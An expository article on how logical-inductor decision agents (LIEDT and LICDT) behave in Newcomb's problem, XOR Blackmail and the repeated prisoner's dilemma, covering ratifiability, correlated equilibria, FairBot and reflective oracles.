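The predictor in Newcomb's problem reacts only to the action it expects, unlike the troll under the bridge, which reacts to the agent's reasons for crossing. The predictor puts 10 in the big box if it expects the agent to one-box (take only that box). An agent that two-boxes (takes both) also gets the 1 in the small box.

LIEDT and LICDT make the same choice in Newcomb's problem, although the theories they are named after, evidential and causal decision theory, are usually taken to disagree about it. Which choice they make depends on whether the predictor has more information about the agent than the agent's own market does. On the textbook account, evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, because a one-boxer almost certainly finds the big box full. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the choice can no longer change what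 is in the big box and the small box always adds 1.

### Learning only from exploration

LICDT stands for "logical inductor causal decision theory". Both agents use a self-referential sentence S_n with threshold ε as the trigger for exploration. On the days when it is true, the agent takes whichever action its market least expects of it on an exploration day, so with two actions each gets roughly half of the exploration. On all other days:

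- LIEDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a);
- LICDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

LICDT therefore judges an action only by what happens when it takes that action as an experiment, like a doctor who trusts only randomised trials. Suppose the agent faces a new case of the gene problem every day. Over all days the habit is correlated with the disease, but exploratory actions don't depend on the gene, so half of the cases on exploration days have the gene whichever action the agent takes. LICDT's market therefore learns the causal theorist's values, −45 for the habit and −50 for abstaining.

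This leaves LICDT short of data. If ε is 1% and there are two actions, each of its estimates uses data from one day in 200.

Demski reports that people at MIRI had discussed both agents since shortly after logical induction was invented, mainly as baselines for better proposals to beat. He worked out how they behave in Newcomb's problem and in a blackmail problem, and found that neither acts as its name suggests.

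### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. The utility on day n is

U_n = 10 × P_n(A_n = 1) − I(A_n = 1),

where A_n = 1 means that the agent one-boxes, A_n = 2 means that it two-boxes, and I(A_n = 1) is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor fills the big box with a probability equal to the market price of one-boxing, and the first term is the average amount this puts in the box. The second term charges a one-boxer for the small box it leaves behind. (This lowers every payoff by 1 compared with the boxes described above, and leaves the differences unchanged.)

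An agent that one-boxed every day would soon have a price near 1 and earn 10 − 1 = 9 a day. LIEDT does not become such an agent. Demski proved that from some day on it two-boxes whenever it isn't exploring:

1. Let p be the price P_n(A_n = 1). By the introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, the market comes to know its own prices, so it is nearly certain of the approximate value of p.
2. It stays nearly certain after conditioning on either action. Exploration keeps the probability of each action at about ε/2 or higher. If the market gives probability δ to being wrong about p, then conditional on an action this probability is at most about 2δ/ε, which shrinks to zero along with δ.
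3. So the conditional expectation of one-boxing approaches 10p − 1, and that of two-boxing approaches 10p.
4. Two-boxing is ahead by 1 at every value of p, so the agent two-boxes.

(Demski's own write-up drops the factor of 10 in step 3, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

The market then learns that the agent two-boxes, and p falls until only exploration keeps it above zero. With ε at 1%, the agent one-boxes on about one day in 200 and earns about 0.045 a day on average.

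The agent is right about each day's payoffs. If p is 0.7, one-boxing yields 6 that day and two-boxing yields 7. But p depends on how often the agent one-boxes. Raising that frequency by one percentage point lowers the daily payoff by 0.01 but, once the market has adjusted, also raises it by 0.10. LIEDT never accepts the small loss for the larger gain because it compares actions at a fixed price, and no single action changes the price it has just read.

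Garrabrant gave a similar example in his essay on the two bills. The agent takes a 5 or a 10, explores by the chicken rule, and receives

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

Taking the 10 adds 0.01 and taking the 5 adds 0.005, but the agent also gets up to 0.1 depending on how confident the market is that it will take the 5. An agent that always took the 5 would earn 0.105. Garrabrant's agent ends up almost always taking the 10, for about 0.01. Starting it off with the habit of almost always taking the 5 would not help, because it would earn slightly more on the rare days when it explored and took the 10, and so it would learn to take the 10.

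The market learns from the agent's record, so a habit of one-boxing causes later boxes to be full. LIEDT ignores this effect because U_n covers only day n. A causal theorist might say that both agents are right, since the prediction is already fixed when they choose, but the effect on later boxes makes that defence weaker here than in a problem that comes only once.

How bad the agent's performance looks also depends on the comparison. In a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, an analysis of a rival decision procedure, Demski objects to judging agents by how far they fall short of the best action in their actual environment. LIEDT would pass that test, because two-boxing is the best action at whatever price the agent faces. He thinks comparing the agent with other agents is more relevant, and an agent that always one-boxes earns 9.

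### A predictor that foresees everything

Now let the predictor know the action itself, including on exploration days. The big box is then full exactly when the agent one-boxes, and the formula becomes

U_n = 10 × I(A_n = 1) − I(A_n = 1) = 9 × I(A_n = 1).

One-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0, so LIEDT learns to one-box. LICDT also learns to one-box, even though it uses only exploration days, which were meant to remove the correlation between act and prediction. The correlation remains because the predictor foresees those days too, so the box is full on every exploration day when the agent one-boxes.

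A predictor need not be perfect for this. Suppose it foresees the action on a share q of days and goes by the market price p on the others, and the market can't tell which days are which. The big box is then full with probability q + (1 − q)p if the agent one-boxes and (1 − q)p if it two-boxes. One-boxing gains 10q and costs 1, so at these stakes both agents one-box once q is above 10%. What matters is whether the predictor knows something about the action that the market does not, and a fairly small advantage can be enough. (A predictor with less computing power than the agent raises different difficulties.)

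### XOR Blackmail

One-boxing is the profitable policy, so a perfect predictor seems to bring out the best in both agents. But the same responsiveness makes them easy to blackmail. In XOR Blackmail, a disaster that costs 2 strikes at random on 1% of days. A blackmailer can foresee both the disaster and the agent's behaviour, and sometimes sends a letter asking for 1. In it he truthfully explains his rule, which is to send the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

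- the disaster is happening;
- the agent will pay if it gets the letter.

In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". The blackmailer doesn't cause the disaster, and paying him doesn't prevent it.

Consider an agent that always pays. On the 99% of days without a disaster it gets a letter and loses 1. On the other days it gets no letter and loses 2. Its average is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01.

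An agent that always refuses gets a letter only on disaster days, and its average is 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02. (Demski writes the utility as −2 for a disaster and −1 for being disposed to pay, which, read literally, charges the payer even when no letter comes and lowers its average to −1.02.)

The textbook causal theorist refuses to pay, because paying costs 1 and cannot affect the disaster, whatever the letter indicates about it. Demski proved that LICDT, which was meant to reason this way, learns to pay. It learns from the exploration days on which it gets a letter. The blackmailer writes only when exactly one of the two statements is true, so on those days there is always a disaster if the agent refuses and never one if it pays. Given a letter, the expected value in LICDT's market is therefore −1 for paying and −2 for refusing, so the agent pays. LIEDT finds the same pattern on all days and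 also pays.

The market's expectations are accurate, because refusal and disaster always go together on days with a letter. But the agent's disposition doesn't affect how often disaster strikes. It only determines which days bring a letter: the many safe days if the agent pays, or the few disastrous ones if it refuses. An agent that settled its response before knowing whether a letter would come could compare −1.01 for paying with −0.02 for refusing, and would refuse. LICDT and LIEDT both add each observation to what they know before they choose, so they compare −1 for paying with −2 for refusing.

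A blackmailer who knows the agent's habits but cannot foresee its exploration has no such power. If the agent usually pays, the blackmailer sends letters on days without a disaster. When the agent explores by refusing, there is still no disaster, and it saves 1. If the agent usually refuses, the blackmailer sends letters on disaster days, and exploring by paying raises the agent's loss from 2 to 3. In both cases the agent learns that refusing is better by 1. Demski states that both agents refuse a fallible blackmailer, though he did not write out a proof.

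| | Newcomb's problem | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook evidential theory | one-box | pay |
| Textbook causal theory | two-box | refuse |
| LIEDT and LICDT, predictor that can't foresee exploration | two-box | refuse |
| LIEDT and LICDT, perfect predictor | one-box | pay |
| Most profitable policy | one-box | refuse |

Both agents act like causal decision theorists when the predictor is no better informed than they are, and like evidential decision theorists when the predictor is perfect. In each case, they fail to follow the most profitable policy in at least one of the two problems.

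### Refusing because it expects to pay

Demski later noticed that these agents can sometimes resist the blackmailer, for what he called an absolutely terrible reason. They can resist if they explore by the chicken rule, which here forbids any action with probability above 1 − ε, and if the disaster is very rare compared with ε.

Let ε be 1% and let the disaster strike on one day in 100,000. Suppose the agent paid on at least 1% of all days. It refuses a letter only when there is a disaster, so at least

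0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00001) = 99.9%

of the letters it gets are letters it pays. The market would learn this and, whenever a letter came, give paying a probability above 99%. The chicken rule would then make the agent refuse. But an agent that refuses gets letters only on disaster days, which contradicts the assumption that it pays so often. The agent must therefore pay on fewer than 1% of days. On most days the blackmailer works out what it would do with a letter, finds that it would refuse, and doesn't write.

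So the agent refuses because it is too sure that it will pay. Its market's predictions are accurate for the letters that arrive, since the agent pays nearly all of those. The refusals are mostly hypothetical, and they make the letters not worth sending.

A rough calculation gives the size of the benefit. If the market's probability of paying, given a letter, settles at its ceiling of 99%, there are 99 paid letters for every refused one. Let s be the share of days on which the agent would pay and d the share of days with a disaster. Paid letters come on safe days when the agent would pay, and refused letters come on disaster days when it would refuse, so

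s × (1 − d) = 99 × d × (1 − s).

With d at one in 100,000, s is about 0.1%, and the agent escapes nearly all the blackmail. With the original disaster rate of 1%, s is one half, so the agent still pays on about half of all days and loses about 0.5 a day, 25 times as much as an agent that always refuses.

The same rule makes the agent do badly in transparent Newcomb, where it can see whether the big box is full before it chooses. The predictor fills the box only if it foresees that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. Because the predictor is perfect, the agent one-boxes every time it sees a full box. If it saw a full box infinitely often, the market's probability of one-boxing, given a full box, would approach 1. But once that probability passed 1 − ε, the chicken rule would make the agent two-box, and the predictor would foresee that and leave the box empty. The agent therefore sees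 a full box only finitely many times and an empty one forever after.

In the blackmail problem, a disaster occasionally brings a letter, and the agent's refusal corrects the market. Transparent Newcomb has no such correction. Each time, the predictor finds that the agent would two-box if it saw a full box, so it leaves the box empty. The agent therefore never observes itself two-boxing with a full box, and nothing lowers the market probability that triggers the rule.

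Demski concluded that the chicken rule is "pretty awful" against perfect predictors, especially those that act on what the agent does after a particular observation. He added that other ways of exploring do only a little better.

### How self-knowledge removes the evidence

Evidential decision theory is known for one-boxing, but LIEDT two-boxes against an equal predictor. The textbook answer is right for an observer who doesn't know the agent's habits and thinks it equally likely that the agent nearly always one-boxes and that it nearly always two-boxes. If this observer sees the agent one-box, she infers that it is a one-boxer, that the predictor knew this, and that the box is full. Her conditional expectation is about 9 for one-boxing and about 0 for two-boxing.

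LIEDT's market already takes into account the agent's habits and the price p that the predictor uses, so the action provides no further evidence about the prediction. In statistical terms, p *screens off* the action from the contents of the box. Similarly, age screens off shoe size from reading ability, because shoe size predicts reading ability among children in general but not among children of the same age. If the predictor is perfect, p no longer screens off the action, because the contents of the box then depend on the action itself.

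Philosophers discovered this effect long before logical inductors, in the dispute about the gene. In their usual version, the habit is smoking and the disease is cancer. The page *Smoking Lesion* describes this problem as needlessly confusing. Ellery Eells and others replied that a deliberating person already knows about her craving, which screens off her choice from the gene. This reply became known as the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire.

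Critics of the tickle defence doubt that people can always detect what motivates them. An agent with a logical inductor doesn't need introspection for this, because the inductor learns the probability of each action from the agent's code and past actions. Demski calls the result a very strong version of the tickle defence. It lets LIEDT smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where the gene rather than smoking causes cancer, but it also leads LIEDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and miss out on the money in the big box.

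Demski also thinks that the textbook contrast is partly misleading, because people tend to give the causal theorist a diagram of causes and the evidential theorist a table of probabilities without checking that the two could describe the same situation. A physical diagram of Newcomb's problem would show the predictor studying the agent beforehand. If the agent knows what the predictor saw, its action may not provide any further evidence. The remaining connection between the prediction and the action is logical, since both come from the same computation. How strong that connection looks depends on how the agent handles uncertainty about the computation.

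### Choices that survive self-knowledge

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed a condition that makes self-knowledge part of rational choice. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent knows that it will make it. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem with the equal predictor:

- An agent sure that it will one-box has p = 1. One-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing would yield 10, so one-boxing is not ratifiable.
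- An agent sure that it will two-box has p = 0. Two-boxing yields 0 and one-boxing would yield −1, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

Jeffrey introduced the condition to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory in cases where the two had disagreed. A logical inductor automatically imposes something like this condition, because LIEDT chooses using a market that has already learned what LIEDT tends to choose.

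Some problems have no ratifiable action. The bystander who reads the market and pays 10 for whichever action had the lower price creates such a problem. Once the agent is sure that it will go left, going right looks better, and vice versa. The usual remedy is to let the agent ratify a *mixed strategy*, a set of probabilities for its actions. At 50% each, both actions look equally good, and knowing the probabilities gives the agent no reason to change them. Joyce defends such solutions by distinguishing what causal decision theory requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. On this view, deliberation must settle the agent's beliefs about its action, and the agent may then take any action that fits those beliefs. LIEDT reaches the same result when the market price hovers around 50 cents.

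Knowing one's own mixed strategy does not help against a predictor that can foresee the coin flip. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the city he predicts the traveller will choose. If Death foresees everything, the traveller dies in either city. Causal decision theory with ratifiability has the traveller choose each city with 50% probability, as if Death might fail to predict the result. An evidential reasoner sees that no choice improves his chances, so he would not pay anything to flee.

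Demski proposed the law of logical causality to close this gap. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning about the event would change the probability it gives to that action. Death's location therefore counts as an effect of the traveller's choice, and whether a perfect predictor fills the box counts as an effect of the player's choice. The gene does not count as an effect if the agent already knows its own decision and the gene can influence the action only through that decision.

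The law describes what LICDT learns from its experiments. If a predictor knows more about the agent's action than the agent does, the prediction varies with the action even when the agent acts at random. An agent that treats its exploration as a fair experiment must conclude that the action causes the prediction.

One reader took the law to mean that the agent knows exactly which action it will take. Demski corrected this with the example of playing rock, paper, scissors against an equally intelligent friend. An agent that leaned towards rock would have reason to switch, so it can't know its move in advance. But it can know that it is evenly balanced between the moves and give each a calibrated probability. The screening off comes from this knowledge of its own deliberation.

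Following the law leads to good policies in some cases and bad ones in others. An agent does better if it treats the contents of a perfect predictor's box as an effect of its choice. But LICDT gets blackmailed because it treats the disaster as an effect of refusing to pay, although the disaster is as frequent for those who pay as for those who refuse. The gene can also be a problem if it works by making the agent's hand slip towards the habit after the agent has decided. Knowing the decision then no longer screens off the gene, and Demski acknowledges that the law may class the gene as an effect of the action. The agent could evaluate only its decision and ignore the slip, but it would then need a way to tell which part of its behaviour is the decision.

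### When LICDT and LIEDT agree

So far the two agents have made the same choices. We should expect this whenever LIEDT settles on one action, because it then takes the other actions only while exploring and so bases its expectations for them on the same days as LICDT does. The agents can differ only over the favoured action, if it leads to a better or worse outcome when chosen deliberately than when taken while exploring.

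Demski excludes that possibility with a condition he calls fairness, though he didn't claim to have found the best definition. A decision problem is *fair* if two agents whose action probabilities approach the same limits also come to expect the same utility from each action, and if this utility doesn't depend on whether the agent is exploring. Troll Bridge isn't fair, because whether the troll punishes a crossing depends on the agent's reason for crossing. A fair problem is *continuous* if a small change in the action probabilities never makes the expected utilities jump.

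Continuous fair problems have equilibria, which are sets of action probabilities that are best responses to the utilities they produce. If LICDT or LIEDT converges on such a problem, it converges to one of these equilibria, which are the same for both agents. The agents may still behave differently, because one may fail to converge or they may converge to different equilibria. For example, an agent might receive 10 times the price that its market gave to the action it takes. If the price of "left" is 0.9, going left yields 9 and going right yields 1, so the agent goes left and confirms the price. An agent could settle on going right in the same way. LIEDT might settle on left and LICDT on right merely because different traders started out rich.

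The theorem Demski did prove about LICDT and LIEDT covers much less. If utility is a fixed function of the action, the same on every day and for both agents, and no two actions have the same utility, then both agents converge to the same behaviour. Exploration makes the market's utility estimates accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, and both agents then take the best one. The theorem applies to the two bills and to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the action alone determines the payoff.

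Demski made a stronger conjecture about problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action and the probabilities its own market gave to its actions, such as Newcomb's problem with the equal predictor. Assuming continuity, he conjectured that LICDT can converge to a given mixed strategy with some choice of logical inductor if and only if LIEDT can converge to it with some, possibly different, choice. Allowing different inductors handles cases like the left and right habits. He couldn't prove the conjecture, though he wouldn't have been surprised if a proof turned out to be fairly easy. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

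He did prove a cleaner result by leaving out logical uncertainty. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* compares causal decision theory (CDT) with evidential decision theory (EDT), describing decision problems as Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes, called its parents. An evidential agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it. A causal agent first deletes the arrows into the action and then conditions on it. The two calculations can differ only if the action is evidence about a cause the agent has not observed.

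Now add a variable D for the agent's choice of mixed strategy, with an arrow from D to the action A, and make two main assumptions:

- *Ratifiability:* the agent knows D when it evaluates its actions.
- *Implementability:* D is the only parent of A, so nothing else influences which action results.

Each action also has at least a small probability ε, so conditioning on it makes sense. Since A depends only on D, and the agent knows D, the action cannot be evidence about anything further back. The evidential and causal expectations are then equal, and the two theories permit the same mixed strategies. Both therefore two-box in Newcomb's problem.

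The agent need not know its strategy exactly. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that it one-boxes with probability 0.500 and with probability 0.505. One-boxing would raise the probability of the second possibility from 50% to only about 50.25%, so it is hardly any evidence about the agent's strategy. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the candidate probabilities. An agent unsure whether it one-boxes 0.1% or 2% of the time knows that both figures are small, but one-boxing would favour the second figure by 20 to 1. Demski therefore states the approximate version of the theorem in terms of ratios.

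Unlike ratifiability, implementability is not a natural assumption for an agent with a logical inductor. In a follow-up, abramdemski (2018) calls implementability the hardest of his assumptions to accept. It requires that the agent's randomisation cut its action off from every other influence. A perfect predictor is compatible with this only if the causal diagram shows the prediction as an effect of the action, which is the law of logical causality again. The theorem can't justify drawing the diagram this way, because it takes the diagram as given.

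### Whether they ought to agree

Demski then proposed that rationality requires the two theories to agree. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, which he described as a set of conjectural sketches, lets the causal theorist use logical as well as physical connections. It counts the resulting expectations as correct only if they match the conditional expectations. *Dutch-Booking CDT* supports this with an earlier version of the betting argument from his work on Troll Bridge. The argument applies only to actions with positive probability, so an agent that never explores could escape it.

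Philosophers have reached related conclusions in other ways. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money on average, and extends it to a series of bets that loses money for certain. Conditional causal decision theory is a variant meant to handle Newcomb's problem and the known counterexamples to causal decision theory. Mohajeri (2023) argued that it reduces to evidential decision theory.

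LICDT and LIEDT both pay when they receive the blackmailer's letter, so getting the theories to agree does not make either of them profitable. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski first concluded that introspective agents have basically one notion of a counterfactual, and that it handles many of the well-known problems badly. He suggested looking for solutions elsewhere, such as in updateless choice, bargaining or exploration that others can predict.

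After a discussion with Benja Fallenstein, Demski added a note that he had become much less optimistic about the general idea. His networks can't represent XOR Blackmail. He had been prepared to say that there is no good account of where causes come from when an agent can't discover them by experiment. But in XOR Blackmail it seems plain that paying doesn't prevent the disaster, and an agent that relies on experiments learns the opposite. Demski wrote that he still had no idea where this intuitive notion of causality comes from, or whether to trust it. A commenter on *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* described a similar difficulty in learning theory. The standard methods assume a fixed causal structure in which an agent acts and its environment responds, and no Bayesian model with that structure can represent repeated XOR Blackmail.

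## Prisoner's dilemma: predicting other agents

The predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing from its forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties have something to win, and each would like to know what the other will do. They choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows (the agent's points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
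| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. If both players are learners and they play each other every day, each has to predict a program that is also predicting it.

### The grain of truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it sees the opponent's moves. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if such learners play the same game forever and see each other's moves, they learn to predict each other. Their play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The theorem requires each learner to start with a "grain of truth",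 which means giving some positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

That condition is hard to meet because the other player is also a learner, and its strategy depends on its own list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting circularity. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes what player 2 expects, which may change player 2's best strategy to one missing from player 1's list. Adding that one may change player 1's best strategy again.

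Putting every program on the list doesn't help, because a learner that could handle the full list would not be a program, and so would not be on the list itself. If it were a program, another program could run it and do the opposite of what it predicts, like the contrarian agent. The list also can't include every strategy, computable or not, because there are too many for each to get a positive probability.

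A small list of strategies can contain a best reply to every belief about which strategy on the list the opponent is using. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, retell an example from Kalai and Lehrer. Each strategy on the list cooperates up to some day, or forever, and defects permanently after that day or once either player has defected. If a player is nearly sure that its opponent will cooperate through day 10 and then stop, and it values tomorrow's points more than half as much as today's, its best plan is to cooperate through day 9 and defect from day 10. That plan is also on the list. But a player with this list cannot recognise an opponent that returns to cooperation after a defection.

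### Forecasts without a model of the opponent

A logical inductor can predict its opponent without a true hypothesis about it. The market has a price for "the opponent cooperates on day n" even if the opponent consults a market of its own. A trader doesn't have to model the whole opponent, and may bet only that the opponent tends to defect on the day after a defection. If that is right, the trader makes money until the prices reflect the pattern.

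This is a weaker guarantee than Kalai and Lehrer's learners have. Their forecasts approach the true probabilities of the opponent's moves, while a logical inductor's forecasts only become good enough that no efficient trader can find a lasting bias in them. A much more powerful opponent could follow a rule that no trader has time to work out. But the test was whether the agent predicts others as well as its resources allow, and the inductor does well on it.

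### An opponent that imitates the agent

In his essay on the two bills, Garrabrant argued that good forecasts are not enough for cooperation. He considered LIEDT with exploration playing against an agent of similar power that tries to imitate it. He gave no numbers, but the payoffs above illustrate his argument.

Let q be the probability that the opponent's market gives to the agent's cooperating, and let the opponent cooperate with probability q. The agent can then expect

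- from cooperating: 2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q;
- from defecting: 3 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

An agent that always cooperated would soon face a q near 1 and get about 2 points a day, while one that always defected would get about 1. The agent therefore benefits from a reputation for cooperating. Suppose it starts with that reputation and explores on 1% of days by taking the action it would not otherwise choose.

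| | q | Cooperating yields | Defecting yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates, except to explore | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| Agent has started to defect | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Opponent is catching on | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Agent defects, except to explore | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

When the agent first defects as an experiment, the opponent doesn't predict it and is as likely to cooperate as on any other day. The agent gets 2.98 on average. Traders who bet on this make money, the conditional expectation of defecting rises above that of cooperating, and the agent begins to defect deliberately. It earns high payoffs for a while, until the opponent's market learns that it is defecting and q falls.

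The agent's score falls with it, but defecting still earns one point more each day. Exploring no longer helps either. When the agent cooperates as an experiment, the opponent doesn't foresee it, and the agent usually gets nothing.

Over the whole history, the opponent became less cooperative as the agent defected more. But the agent's market can forecast q before the agent moves, and q screens off the action from the opponent's reply, as the price did in Newcomb's problem. A trader who bet that the opponent would cooperate today if the agent did would lose on nearly every exploration day. Garrabrant concludes that in the long run the agent regards the opponent's expectation as independent of its own action.

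By the end, each side correctly expects the other to defect about 99% of the time. The agent also accurately estimates how much it would earn by cooperating on a given day, because it keeps trying it. It has no false belief like the one the agent that took the five dollars had about the ten, but it still gets about 1 point a day when it could have had about 2.

The outcome would change if the opponent could foresee the agent's experiments often enough. Being as clever as the agent and willing to imitate it is not sufficient. Suppose the opponent knows the agent's actual move on a share s of days and copies it, and cooperates with probability q on the other days. Suppose also that the agent's market can't tell the two kinds of days apart. Then cooperating yields 2s + (1 − s) × 2q and defecting yields s + (1 − s) × (1 + 2q). The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates once s is above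 one half. In the extreme case, two exact copies read the same market and explore on the same days. Their moves always match, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and both learn to cooperate.

### Correlated equilibria, kinda

Garrabrant's argument covers one opponent in one game. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, an essay from the same research forum, has a more general result about logical inductors of similar strength that play a game repeatedly.

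A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over the players' joint moves. Each move it assigns to a player must be a best reply to what the others are likely to do, given that assignment. For example, a driver who sees a green traffic light does best to go, because the drivers on the other road probably see red. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round.

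Simple learning rules are known to lead there. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, studied players who switch moves with probabilities proportional to their regret at not having used other moves in the past. They proved that the frequencies of joint moves converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The essay on logical inductors adapts an older proof, from 1997, about players with calibrated forecasts:

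1. Sort the days into small cells according to the market's prices for the joint outcomes. (The cells need blurred edges, because traders' orders must change continuously with prices.)
2. By calibration, the outcomes on the days in a cell occur about as often as the prices in that cell predict.
3. Apart from a vanishing share of days, the agent makes a move only in cells where the prices make it the best move. The proof takes this from a companion piece, *Logical Inductor Lemmas*.
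4. A move that is a best reply to each of several forecasts is also a best reply to their average. So each move the agent makes regularly is a best reply to what the others in fact did on the days it made that move.

The frequencies need not converge, so the result concerns any mix of outcomes that they keep returning to. The result also requires a condition that the essay calls "no subjective dependencies", which means that, in the limit, conditioning on the agent's own move must not change the probabilities its market assigns to the others' moves. Without this condition, the move that looks best to an evidential reasoner may not be a best reply in the game-theoretic sense, and step 4 fails.

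In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is never a best reply to the other player's action, so no correlated equilibrium includes it. The result therefore implies that inductor agents defect on almost all days if they meet the condition and their exploration fades out.

A stronger opponent can break the condition. The essay's example is a version of matching pennies in which the agent gets 1 if the two coins differ, nothing if both show tails, and a small amount, say 0.01, if both show heads. The opponent wants the coins to match, and it can compute which side the agent's market favours but cannot foresee exploration. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads about half the time and the agent gets about 0.5 a day. The inductor agent ends up playing heads almost always and getting 0.01. It can fool its opponent only when it explores, which becomes vanishingly rare. Its market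 gives a probability near 1 to the opponent matching whichever side the agent plays, so the agent's own move is strong evidence about the opponent's. The outcome is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium.

The essay assumes the condition without deriving it. One reader asked whether there was a proof for any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. Exact copies that share a market clearly fail the condition, because each copy's move determines the other's. They are also the pair that learns to cooperate.

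The agents also don't have to reach a Nash equilibrium of the single game. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose one agent's market has a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even days, and the other's has such a trader for odd days. The first agent then goes straight on even days and the second on odd days, and each learns to swerve on the other's days. The habit should survive even after both traders have run out of money, because an agent that experiments with going straight on the wrong day crashes. Taking turns like this is a correlated equilibrium of Chicken but not one of its three Nash equilibria, though it is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The essay only sketches this argument, but describes it as plausible that inductors generally fall into such superstitious but stable patterns.

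### Cooperation by proof

Agents that rely on proofs can cooperate in a single round, without a record of past play. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, describes a program called FairBot that reads its opponent's source code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

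Two FairBots might seem doomed to wait for each other. Löb's theorem shows that they don't. Let C be the sentence "both cooperate".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves C. Then it proves of each FairBot that it cooperates.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so C is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □C → C.
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

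Both therefore find their proofs and cooperate. The argument has the same form as the one that made an agent take five dollars instead of ten, except that here the self-fulfilling proof has a good result. As long as Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. However, it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot, a more elaborate program in the same work, defects against those programs and still cooperates with FairBot.

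FairBot follows a fixed rule about when to cooperate. It never compares the payoffs of its two actions, so it has no reason to run experiments that might teach it to defect. But it must be able to read its opponent's code, which Meulemans and colleagues consider a limitation of the whole approach.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this guarantee is lost when market prices replace the proofs. Suppose two agents each cooperate when their own market gives the other's cooperation a probability above 0.9. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both self-fulfilling forecasts, and the traders' starting wealth may determine which one occurs.

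### Oracles that settle mutual predictions

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, remove the circularity in the Bayesian learner's beliefs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program give this output with probability above p?" The programs may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

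The random answers prevent the paradox of the contrarian agent. When that agent asks whether it is more likely than not to go left, the oracle answers yes half the time. The agent then goes left half the time, and both answers are permissible. The market's price for this agent only approaches 0.5, whereas the oracle's answers are consistent from the start. (If a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some output.)

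Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem for the class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can follow. This class contains every computable strategy, a mixture that gives each member some weight, and a best reply to that mixture. A learner that holds this mixture as its beliefs and plays the best reply is therefore following a strategy that its opponent considers possible.

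They prove several things about how such players fare:

- Every computable game has a Nash equilibrium made up of strategies in the class.
- In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs come to play as in an approximate Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem promises.
- If the players don't know the game, or even that they have opponents, they can use Thompson sampling. A player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1.

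Earlier work had seemed to rule this out. One impossibility theorem assumes, roughly, that for every randomising strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one that uses only moves the randomising strategy makes fairly often. This class violates that assumption. Another theorem considers games with a small random amount added to every payoff, so that two moves are never exactly tied. Players of matching pennies then have no reason to randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or pass up easy wins. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two moves are exactly tied.

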